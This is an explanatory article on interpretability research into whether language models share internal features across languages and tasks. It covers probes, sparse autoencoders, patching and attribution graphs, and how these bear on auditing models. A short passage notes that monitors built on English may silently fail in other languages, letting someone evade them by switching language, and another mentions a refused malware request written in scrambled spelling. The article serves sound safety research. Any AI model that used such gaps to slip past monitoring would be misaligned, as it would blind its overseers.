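# Internal representations that language models share across languages and tasks, and whether they can be identified and audited

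## What does it mean for a language model to share a representation?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A single model can handle dozens of languages and many tasks with one set of learned numbers, called its weights. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what these networks compute internally, want to know how much a model also reuses its internal encodings. It might encode a meaning the same way in English and in Chinese, or use the same parts to carry out the same operation in two different tasks. An encoding that serves several languages or tasks in this way is called a shared representation. The answer matters in practice because some researchers hope to check models for dangerous behaviour by examining their internals, and most interpretability work so far uses English text.

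In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The prompts used the words "small", "petit" and "小", and the expected answers were "large", "grand" and "大". Because the words are written differently in each language, anything the three runs share inside the model can hardly come from the spelling.

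### From tokens to activations

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or single characters. For example, "contraire", the French word for "opposite", is split into more than one token. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) work on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next.

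To answer the antonym question, the model has to bring information about "small" to the end of the prompt and then turn it into its opposite. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports that in models of various sizes and designs, some attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) do the second step almost directly, mapping "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

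An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a vector x leaves the layer as x plus whatever the layer computed. This running sum is the residual stream. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) describes it as the cumulative representation that all later layers read from and write to. In the five fairly small models studied in the paper, it holds between 2,048 and 3,072 numbers per token. Because later layers all work from this sum, changing it at one layer changes the input to all of them. Most of the causal experiments on sharing rely on this.

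### Features, and why neurons are a poor guide to them

A person can't interpret two thousand numbers without some way to split them into parts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the account that most researchers now start from. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French" or "this word concerns size", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of possible activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, and any further features add terms in the same way. On this account, an idealised activation near the end of the French prompt would be the sum of a term for smallness, a term for "opposite of" and a term for French. If sharing were perfect, the Chinese prompt would give the same sum with only the language term changed.

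Individual neurons in a language model, meaning single coordinates of a feed-forward layer, rarely seem to represent just one feature. Most respond strongly to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues showed how this happens by training a tiny network to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and only two numbers in h, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly absent, the network represented more of them, using directions that were not perpendicular. This causes interference,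 since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference. A neuron is then one axis of a space that holds more features than it has dimensions, so it lies partly along several features' directions and responds to all of them.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition also isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, for instance, that features could be exactly perpendicular but not line up with the neurons.

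A neuron active on both "petit" and "小" is weak evidence of a shared representation, because it may be responding to smallness both times or to two different things that happen to overlap on that neuron. Researchers therefore look for feature directions instead, often with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. However, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a satisfying formal definition of a feature remains elusive, and that the strong thesis that every concept is a linear direction is false for some models. Claims that two languages share "the same feature" are therefore vague too.

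### Four claims under one name

"The model shares its representation of smallness between English and French" can mean at least four different things:

- Similarity: the activations on the two prompts look alike by some numerical measure.
- Transfer: a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, learns to recognise smallness from English prompts and also recognises it in French ones.
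- Interchangeability: an experimenter can take the smallness feature from the English run, put it into the French run, and get the effect that the French run's own feature would have had.
- Same circuit: the whole chain of components from "small" to the answer, with the connections between them, is the same in both languages.

These run roughly from less to more demanding, but meeting a later one doesn't always imply meeting the earlier ones. For example, a probe uses only one direction, so it can transfer between activations that look quite different overall. Bogdanov and Huang similarly distinguish the geometry of activations, the overlap of active features, and the effect of swapping feature values, and note that the three "need not agree".

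The clearest case of similarity without transfer comes from *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026), in which small one-layer models were trained on two invented languages with no token in common. Both languages described addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. In each language, the activations for the different answers varied mainly along eight directions. The two sets of directions nearly coincided, with an overlap of 0.944 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.211 for random directions. The model also depended on these directions, since deleting one language's eight while the model was working in the other language lowered accuracy by almost 99 percentage points.

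However, the direction for a given answer in one language was nearly unrelated to the direction for the same answer in the other. The average cosine between them was 0.015, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. A classifier trained in one language to detect a sum of zero scored 0.502 in the other, where chance was 0.5.

The reason is that addition alone doesn't determine which number each label stands for. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero k keeps every correct sum correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b). Including shifts, Riemenschneider and Frank count 12,656 relabellings consistent with addition, so training doesn't force the model to use the same one for both languages. They then added a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, which depends on order and rules out every relabelling except the one that leaves all numbers unchanged. The average cosine rose to 0.843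 and the classifier's score to 0.759.

In the antonym example, the corresponding failure would be a model that keeps its English and French answers in the same few dimensions but uses the same direction for "large" in English as for "cold" in French. An overall similarity score would be high, but an English probe for "large" would be useless on the French prompt. Real models are unlikely to fail this badly because, as Riemenschneider and Frank note, natural text links languages through shared tokens, parallel passages and sentences that mix languages. They expect these links to be weaker for rarely mentioned things and for languages with less training text, but they haven't tested this.

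Similarity scores can also mislead because two activations could match in nearly every dimension but differ in the few that matter. *Talking Heads* describes how two language models write certain information into small subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one of these subspaces has only three dimensions. So when *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) finds that languages in which a model behaves alike also tend to have similar activations, the result is encouraging but does not establish causation, as the paper acknowledges.

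Transfer, in turn, doesn't establish interchangeability. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, even if the model never uses it. For example, the activations in the French run might encode smallness in a way that no later layer uses. An English probe would still detect it, but replacing it with heat wouldn't change the answer.

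The available evidence makes it hard to say how often this happens with probes, but features that recur reliably and have little effect are easy to find. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features involved in starting a translation in two of Google's Gemma models. In each model, 22 features recurred across four combinations of languages, but only one of the 22 consistently affected translation quality when strengthened or removed. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) reports a similar result for Yami, an Austronesian language. Activations in nine models grouped Yami with other low-resource and Austronesian languages, but altering language-specific neurons did no demonstrably better than altering random ones. This is a single case study in a position paper, and the lack of a clear difference may be due to how Hsieh and Lian chose the neurons.

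To test whether representations are interchangeable, experimenters have to swap one for another. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a strict version of this test. The experimenters record the activation for "mill" while a model translates the Spanish "molino" into English, average it with recordings from other language pairs, and insert the result while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model then outputs the French word for "mill", the averaged activation represented the concept independently of the languages it came from.

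Lindsey and colleagues made a comparable swap in the antonym prompts. They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from English, and the model answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that grammatical representations are shared too. Interventions trained on one language worked significantly better in others than control interventions did, though this does not show that the representations are fully interchangeable.

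Even a successful swap doesn't show that the two languages use the same circuit throughout. The French run has to end in "grand" and the English one in "large", so at least the last steps must differ. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) locates much of this difference in the final layers, where changing a small set of language features changes the output language. The differences may go further. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual in the antonym prompts, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit diagrams for all three. Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked directly for shared circuits in English and Chinese grammar, and found evidence of them where the two languages use the same grammatical process. This evidence doesn't show that the model shares circuits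 for everything else it does in the two languages.

### Identifying a feature and auditing with it

To identify a feature, an analyst has to find it, find it again in a second analysis, and name it correctly. Suppose a dictionary entry activates on "small", "petit" and "小". The labels "smallness", "any adjective of size" and "word in quotation marks" all fit these three prompts, and the analyst can tell which is right only by testing the entry on more texts. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work similarly, into decomposing the network, describing its parts, and validating the descriptions. They treat monitoring and auditing as an application of these methods, with its own open problems.

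An audit investigates whether a model has undesired behaviour or objectives, and what causes them. Other people act on its conclusion, such as a developer who is deciding whether to release the model. The auditor therefore needs more than a correct label for a feature. They need to know that the feature is active whenever the behaviour occurs, and that the model has no other way to produce it. If the smallness feature is inactive on a Swahili prompt, the model may not be representing smallness, or it may be using a different feature for it. Identifying the feature correctly in English doesn't show which is true. A feature with an imprecise label could still serve an auditor well if it reliably predicted the behaviour in every language that matters.

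Shared features would save auditors a lot of work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Repeating this for dozens of languages is hardly feasible. Bogdanov and Huang note that one analysis could cover all languages if representations are shared. Otherwise, each language needs its own. Similarly, a deception check developed on one task, such as detecting simple factual lies, would be far more valuable if it also worked on another, such as detecting misleading financial advice.

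How much sharing an auditor needs depends on the tool. A monitor that only reads activations requires transfer. Suppressing a behaviour in every language by switching off a feature found in English requires interchangeability. An explanation of why the model did something in English holds for Chinese only if the relevant part of the circuit is the same. Overall similarity is often the easiest of the four to measure, but it guarantees none of the other three.

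An auditor who wrongly assumes that a representation is shared across languages gets no sign of the mistake, because a monitor that fails in some language gives low scores there, just as it would for a well-behaved model. A user could then evade the monitor by switching languages. The danger is probably greatest for languages with little training text, where Riemenschneider and Frank expect alignment to be least reliable. Researchers have also examined these languages least. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of the field, found a considerable skew against them.

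## How are shared features found and measured?

The four claims need different kinds of evidence. A claim of similarity requires only a comparison of activations recorded while the model reads the same text in two languages. A claim of transfer requires a probe, a claim of interchangeability requires an intervention, and a claim about a whole circuit requires a map of which features influence which.

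### Comparing whole activations

The usual score for overall similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher runs the same n sentences through the model in English and in French, and records one activation per sentence at some layer. Stacked as rows, these give two matrices, X for English and Y for French, where the fifth row of each comes from the same sentence. After subtracting the mean of each column, the linear version of the score, as *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) defines it, is

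CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two tables, one per language, that list how similar each sentence is to every other. CKA is high when the sentences that resemble each other in English also resemble each other in French.

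Rotating all the French activations doesn't change the score. Even with a perfect score of 1, a classifier trained in one language could therefore be useless in the other, which is the kind of failure Riemenschneider and Frank found.

CKA also comes out too high when there are few sentences and many dimensions. For 60 sentences represented by independent random numbers in 3,072 dimensions, the formula above gives about 0.98. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it's still a good idea to recompute the score with the French rows shuffled. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), which studies African languages, uses a corrected estimator and notes that earlier work has questioned whether CKA's assumptions hold across languages. Bogdanov and Huang use CKA only to choose which layers to study, and test for sharing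 by other means.

### Splitting activations into features

To say which features two languages share, a researcher first needs a list of features, and this usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The version that Bogdanov and Huang train takes an activation x and computes

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = ReLU(TopK(z, K))

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, computes a score for every entry in the dictionary. The second keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The third, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by multiplying each remaining entry's direction by its score and adding the results. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Bogdanov and Huang use a dictionary with four times as many entries as the activation has numbers, or between 8,192 and 12,288 entries, and set K to 128.

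The limit on active entries is the main thing that encourages them to correspond to separate properties of the text. Without it, the network could copy any activation perfectly using an arbitrary mixture of entries, because there are more entries than dimensions. To impose sparsity, some SAEs instead penalize the total strength of the active features. Others use JumpReLU, a function that sets a feature to zero unless its score passes a threshold learned for that feature.

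An SAE's reconstruction of an activation never quite equals the original. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measure reconstruction quality as 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖, where x is the original activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. They note that this quality limits what an analysis of features can establish, because changing features does not affect the remaining error. For example, they found a signal in the middle layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B that affected which language the model wrote in and behaved like a single direction, but no set of SAE features they tried reproduced its effect. A model may therefore have a shared feature even if an analyst doesn't find it in the SAE.

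The text used to train the dictionary also affects the measurement. If Swahili is rare in that text, an entry that helps only with Swahili barely reduces the total error, so training may never produce it. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. The dictionary might describe Swahili text with an assortment of poorly fitting entries, which makes Swahili look less like English than it is. Or the only entries that respond to Swahili might be those that were useful for English, which makes the two languages look more alike than they are because everything peculiar to Swahili is left in the error. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* avoids this problem by training its dictionaries on equal amounts of text from five languages, but many studies use dictionaries that somebody else trained. Even with ideal data, two training runs can produce different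 dictionaries.

### Counting the features that two texts have in common

Given a dictionary, the simplest measure of sharing is the Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union. If A is the set of features active on an English text and B the set active on its French translation, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose 120 features are active on an English text, 110 on its French translation, and 60 on both. The union has 120 + 110 − 60 = 170 features, so the overlap is 60/170 = 0.35. To interpret that number, the researcher needs to repeat the count with an unrelated French text. If the totals are the same but only 20 features are active on both texts, the overlap is 20/210 = 0.10, and the difference between 0.35 and 0.10 is the evidence for shared meaning.

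Lindsey and colleagues measured how much features overlap across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version, and computed the overlap separately at each layer. For a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages.

Unrelated texts overlap because some features respond to nearly everything. *LangFIR* (2026) shows two examples from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One is active 88% of the time, whatever the text, and the other responds to headings and punctuation. Features for position in the text would have the same effect. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared English sentences with unrelated Russian ones of similar length and found an average overlap of 0.13.

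In extreme cases, nearly all the features that activate are common ones, so tasks can overlap heavily by chance. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.906 between tasks, but only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features were ever active, and each task's set combined the features active across many messages. If each task had activated 47 or 48 of those 50 at random, the expected overlap would have been between about 0.89 and 0.92. The paper warns that its figures may be inflated for this reason.

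Researchers can compare two features by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of texts on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Rare features hardly ever coincide by chance, so a low score is weak evidence that they differ. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares a new kind of dictionary with a standard one, 85% of the features in one new dictionary had no close counterpart by this measure. The figure would have been 97% for equally rare features that were active at random.

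The measured overlap also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. Jaccard overlap counts a feature that is barely on the same as one that dominates the activation. Suppose that 40 of the 60 shared features in the invented example are strong in English but very weak in French. Raising the threshold enough to drop them from the French count would reduce the overlap from 60/170 to 20/170, or 0.12. The baseline would probably fall too, but not necessarily by the same proportion. Karne counts any activation above zero, relying on JumpReLU's learned thresholds to remove the weakest ones. A TopK dictionary has no such threshold, and keeps its K highest-scoring features (as long as the scores are positive) even when none of them fits the text well.

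Several other choices move the number around:

- Set sizes. If 200 features are active in one text and 50 in the other, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if all 50 are shared. This could easily happen when the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits one language into more pieces than another.
- Which tokens to use. Karne takes features from the last token of each sentence only, and reports that averaging over all tokens separated translations from unrelated sentences less cleanly.
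- The size of the dictionary. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features seemed to become more specific as dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary may show less sharing in the same model.
- The denominator. Bogdanov and Huang divide the number of shared features by K instead of by the union. If each text has exactly K active features, a shared fraction of 50% on their scale is a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33.

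For these reasons, I would be wary of comparing overlap scores between papers. Comparisons within one paper that use one dictionary and a matched baseline are much safer.

### Does overlap rise with length because of meaning?

In *Circuits Updates* (September 2025), Jermyn and Gurnee revisited the overlap measurements in Claude 3.5 Haiku and noticed that, oddly, the overlap between the English and French versions of a text rose with the text's length.

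They considered two explanations for the rise in overlap. The overlap might come mostly from activations unrelated to meaning, such as features that activate weakly by mistake or that track position in the text, and these could accumulate in longer passages. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it reads, and this representation might be more similar across languages. The second explanation is almost certainly true over the first few tokens, but it was unclear why the rise continued well beyond them.

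To separate the two, Jermyn and Gurnee compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. Last sentences aren't longer than first ones on average, so the two scores should be about equal if overlap depended only on the amount of text, but the last sentences tended to overlap more. When they repeated this with unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences tended to overlap less than the first ones. This fits a model that starts with generic features and moves on to more specific ones as the topic becomes clear.

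Position features probably don't explain the trend. Features for "late in the text" would raise the overlap between any two last sentences, but the baseline overlap between unrelated ones didn't rise. Spurious activations could still contribute to the score, and the baseline doesn't show what the extra shared features represent. By the last sentence the model has processed the whole paragraph, so the two versions may share features for the general topic more than for what that sentence says.

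The note covers one pair of languages, and Anthropic's team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But whichever explanation is right, texts of different lengths give different overlaps, so the baseline has to match in length. Karne, for example, pairs each sentence with an unrelated one whose length differs by at most three words.

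### Scoring one feature across many languages

Jaccard overlap describes a pair of texts. To describe a single feature across several languages at once, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each feature f, it counts the text sequences in language l on which f is active at least once, and divides by the total over all languages to get a share p_l. The score is

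H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l

divided by its largest possible value, log 5 for five languages, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one active equally often in all five scores 1.

In two invented examples, a feature whose activity splits 40/30/20/5/5 across the five languages has a normalised entropy of about 0.84, and one that splits 96/1/1/1/1 has about 0.14. The first is clearly more multilingual, though 0.84 may suggest a more even split than this one, in which two of the five languages together account for only a tenth of the activity.

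Unlike the overlap between translations, the entropy score doesn't depend on whether texts have the same meaning. A feature that responded to "small" in English and to football in French would score very high, and so would the Llama feature that is active 88% of the time. High entropy shows that a feature is active in many languages, but someone has to read the texts that activate it or run it on translations to show that it means the same thing in each.

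The paper computes the score in two ways, once on a large balanced sample and once on the 100 sequences that activate the feature most strongly. The two scores can differ, because a feature could be weakly active in every language while its strongest activations are all in English. To summarise a layer, the paper averages the scores of its features, weighting each by how often it is active, which gives common features a lot of influence. For example, a layer could have thirty features that are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, plus one language marker that is active on 60% of tokens and scores 0.1. The weighted average would be 0.37, which makes the layer look fairly language-specific even though thirty of its thirty-one features are multilingual.

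Cut-offs can matter even more than weights. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies an entropy score called SAE-LAPE only to features that, in at least one language, are active in 98% of examples and on 10% of tokens. A feature for smallness would never qualify, since most texts don't mention size. The score can therefore find features that mark a language or a script, but it is nearly useless for measuring how much meaning is shared. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used SAE-LAPE and identified 503 language-shared features out of about two million, but this does not show that models share almost nothing across languages.

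### Probes

A probe turns an activation x into a single score, usually w · x + b, where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. To test for transfer, researchers train the probe on one language or task and apply it to another without retraining.

Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe trained to detect harmful English requests gives two harmful French requests scores of 0.40 and 0.30, and two harmless ones 0.35 and 0.10. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs of harmful and harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

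AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm needs a threshold. If the auditor had set the alarm at 0.5 because that worked well in English, it would not go off for any of the four French requests, even if the order were perfect and the AUROC were 1. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC in a new language and still be useless as a monitor until someone recalibrates it with labelled examples in that language.

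A probe can also transfer well between languages without detecting the feature it was meant to find. If the positive training examples about smallness are mostly about animals, the probe may learn to detect animals. Translating the test set into French preserves this flaw, so the probe will do well there too. A translated test set can therefore show that whatever the probe detects is shared across languages, but not that the probe detects smallness.

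Researchers can also train the classifier on SAE features instead of the raw activation, which makes it easier to see what the classifier relies on. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) did this in five languages and compared the 20 most important features in each. The Jaccard overlap between languages was often only 0.06 to 0.26, or about two to eight features in common. This may understate how much the languages share, because when several features carry similar information, a classifier may rely on one of them in English and another in Spanish, although all of them are active in both.

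The logit lens and the Jacobian lens also read activations without changing them, but they return the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, rather than a score for a chosen property.

### Patching and its controls

Patching tests whether the model uses the information that a probe or lens can read from its activations. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves an activation. They then run it on a second prompt, the target, replace the corresponding activation with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

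It's possible to do this with individual features. Bogdanov and Huang take the same maths problem solved in two languages and find the set S of features active in both. They replace the target's values for the features in S with the donor's, and leave every other feature alone. If f is the target's original list of feature values and f′ the edited one, the new activation works out as

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

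so the SAE's reconstruction error stays in place and can't cause the result. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. After subtracting the disruption that a same-language swap causes, they divide by the number of swapped features. A low value is supposed to mean that the features are interchangeable.

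Little disruption could also mean that the features have no effect, since swapping values that no later layer uses would disrupt nothing. As controls, Bogdanov and Huang repeat the swap with values from a different problem and with random values. The swap between two versions of the same problem was less disruptive than the different-problem swap in 86% of comparisons, and than the random swap in 93%. So the values generally do matter, and those from the other language are usually more suitable than random ones. The percentages show how often the same-problem swap did less damage, but not how much less.

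Random values need to be chosen carefully, because a vector unlike anything the model normally computes may disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to content. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which patches facts about capital cities from a model of one language into a model of another, draws its random donor from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. It also measures a ceiling by patching in the target model's own representation of the donor country. With both measurements, readers can tell whether a result is halfway to the ceiling or barely above the random donor.

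Qian and Scherrer show that patching results can be badly misleading without an unrelated donor for comparison. They found sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and poorly in another, then copied the activation at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. Where the successful run was a translation into English, they scored the patched output from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters and words it shared with the correct English translation. Compared with the unpatched output, the patch raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16. Without an unrelated donor, this increase could be mistaken for evidence that the activation at layer 16 carries the meaning of the sentence.

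But a donor taken from a completely different sentence gave almost the same gains, 7.8 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. The patch at layer 16 made the model write in English, and that alone brought the output much closer to an English reference. The matching donor gained noticeably more only at layer 17, 36.1 points against 31.8. The result was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test, where patching from a language in which the model answered correctly gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17, while donors from other questions stayed close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. When Qian and Scherrer used the average of all successful activations as the donor, it reproduced the switch to English but couldn't supply the answer to any particular question.

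Even a successful, well-controlled patch shows only that the model can use the other language's representation, not that it normally does. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "opposite of" features with "synonym of" features in the antonym prompts, they had to set the new features to six times their natural strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, repeats a related warning that a patch may activate a dormant pathway, which could drive the output but plays no part in it on ordinary text. To show that the model normally uses the representation, researchers also need to suppress the features at realistic strengths and check that the behaviour weakens, preferably over many different words and phrasings.

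### Tracing a circuit

Researchers use transcoders to study how features influence one another, which the methods described so far do not show. An SAE reconstructs the same activation it receives, but a transcoder uses the input of a feed-forward layer to predict that layer's output, with a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature then represents a step in the model's computation, with inputs that activate it and an effect on the layer's predicted output.

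The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues introduced lets a feature write to its own layer and to every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the features there are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

and the prediction for the feed-forward output at layer l adds up contributions from that layer and all the earlier ones:

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for k = 1 to l

Training minimises the squared error in ŷ, plus a sparsity penalty of λ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i) for each feature i, where λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the penalty is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

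Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter maps because their features write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. This merging may hide real interactions. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer map does not show.

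To draw the map, called an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder on one particular prompt. They add back the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, and hold fixed both the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. With these frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

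A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

which is the activation of s times the strength of its connection to t through all the frozen paths. The arrows into t add up to its total input before the threshold. In an invented case, if a smallness feature has activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say large" feature, it contributes 1.0 to that feature's input.

Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so the method prunes everything that has little influence on the answer. By default, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The choice of cut-off affects which features seem to be shared. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at the mildest setting shown and 27 at the harshest. A feature may be missing from the pruned English or French graph because its influence fell just below the cut-off there. This may partly explain why many of the features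 active in all three antonym prompts didn't appear in all three of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs.

A graph describes the substitute model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original and test it by intervening on the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. One layer after a change, the substitute and original models responded in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These results support using graphs to find individual steps worth testing, but give much less support to the claim that two whole graphs match because the underlying computations do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

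Two of the gaps matter most for comparing languages. The first is that attention patterns are frozen, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In the antonym prompts, the "opposite" features seem to produce "large" mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, so the graph misses the central step of the computation. The second gap is the error nodes. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to how unusual the text was. If they are right, text in a language that was rare in the transcoder's training data could also produce mostly error nodes.

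## Do models use the same features for different languages?

Models use the same features across languages for some words and grammatical categories. The most detailed example is the antonym circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for English, French and Chinese versions of a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" and found much the same structure in each. They divide the computation into an operation (taking the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language. If these parts are separate, researchers should be able to change one without affecting the others, even when the replacement features come from a prompt in a different language.

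### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the French run, early features at the word "petit" represent its connection with size. The model combines the tokens of "contraire", which activates "opposite" features that also respond in other languages. In the middle layers at the last position, these features change where attention heads attend, which activates features that favour words for "large". Other features track the language by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text or to the beginning of a French document. The "large" features and the French features together make "grand" the most likely answer.

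Lindsey and colleagues then changed the operation from antonym to synonym. In each of the three antonym prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. The "say large" features weakened, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same.

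This edit set the features to six times their natural strength, but in each language it began to work at about four times their natural strength. If the English features had fit French or Chinese poorly, those prompts should have needed a stronger edit than the English prompt did. Whatever makes the edit require more than natural strength seems to affect English about as much as the other two languages.

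The operand edit, which replaced smallness with heat, also used features from an English prompt. Many features seem to respond simply to the words "small" and "hot", and Lindsey and colleagues chose those that most influenced the answer. The edit therefore shows that the information needed to find an antonym carries over between languages, but the model may represent other information about the word separately in each language.

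To change the output language, the researchers replaced the language-tracking features in the first few layers with those of another language, and the model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language. In all these experiments, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

Lindsey and colleagues call the shared features language-independent because texts in many languages activate them and because 20 of 27 features were active on all three prompts. However, they had already sorted those 27 into multilingual groups, so 20 out of 27 isn't the proportion of all active features that the languages share. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the circuits match better when features are grouped than when they are compared one by one. An auditor who followed a single "opposite" feature from English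 into Chinese could find that it was still active but that other features in its group now accounted for most of the group's effect.

English also had a special role in the circuit. The multilingual "say large" features often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which relied more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features worked partly by suppressing other features that would have suppressed the English word but promoted "large" in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but has English as its default output. One circuit can't show whether this comes from the amount of English in the training text. Testing that would require comparing models trained on different mixtures of languages.

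### How much do whole paragraphs share?

Three short prompts are a small sample, and Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, biased towards what their tools can reveal. They also compared translated paragraphs, which covered more text. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, and this difference was largest in the middle layers. Features near the model's beginning and end were highly language-specific. This makes sense because the model has to turn French tokens into something more abstract at the start and produce French tokens at the end.

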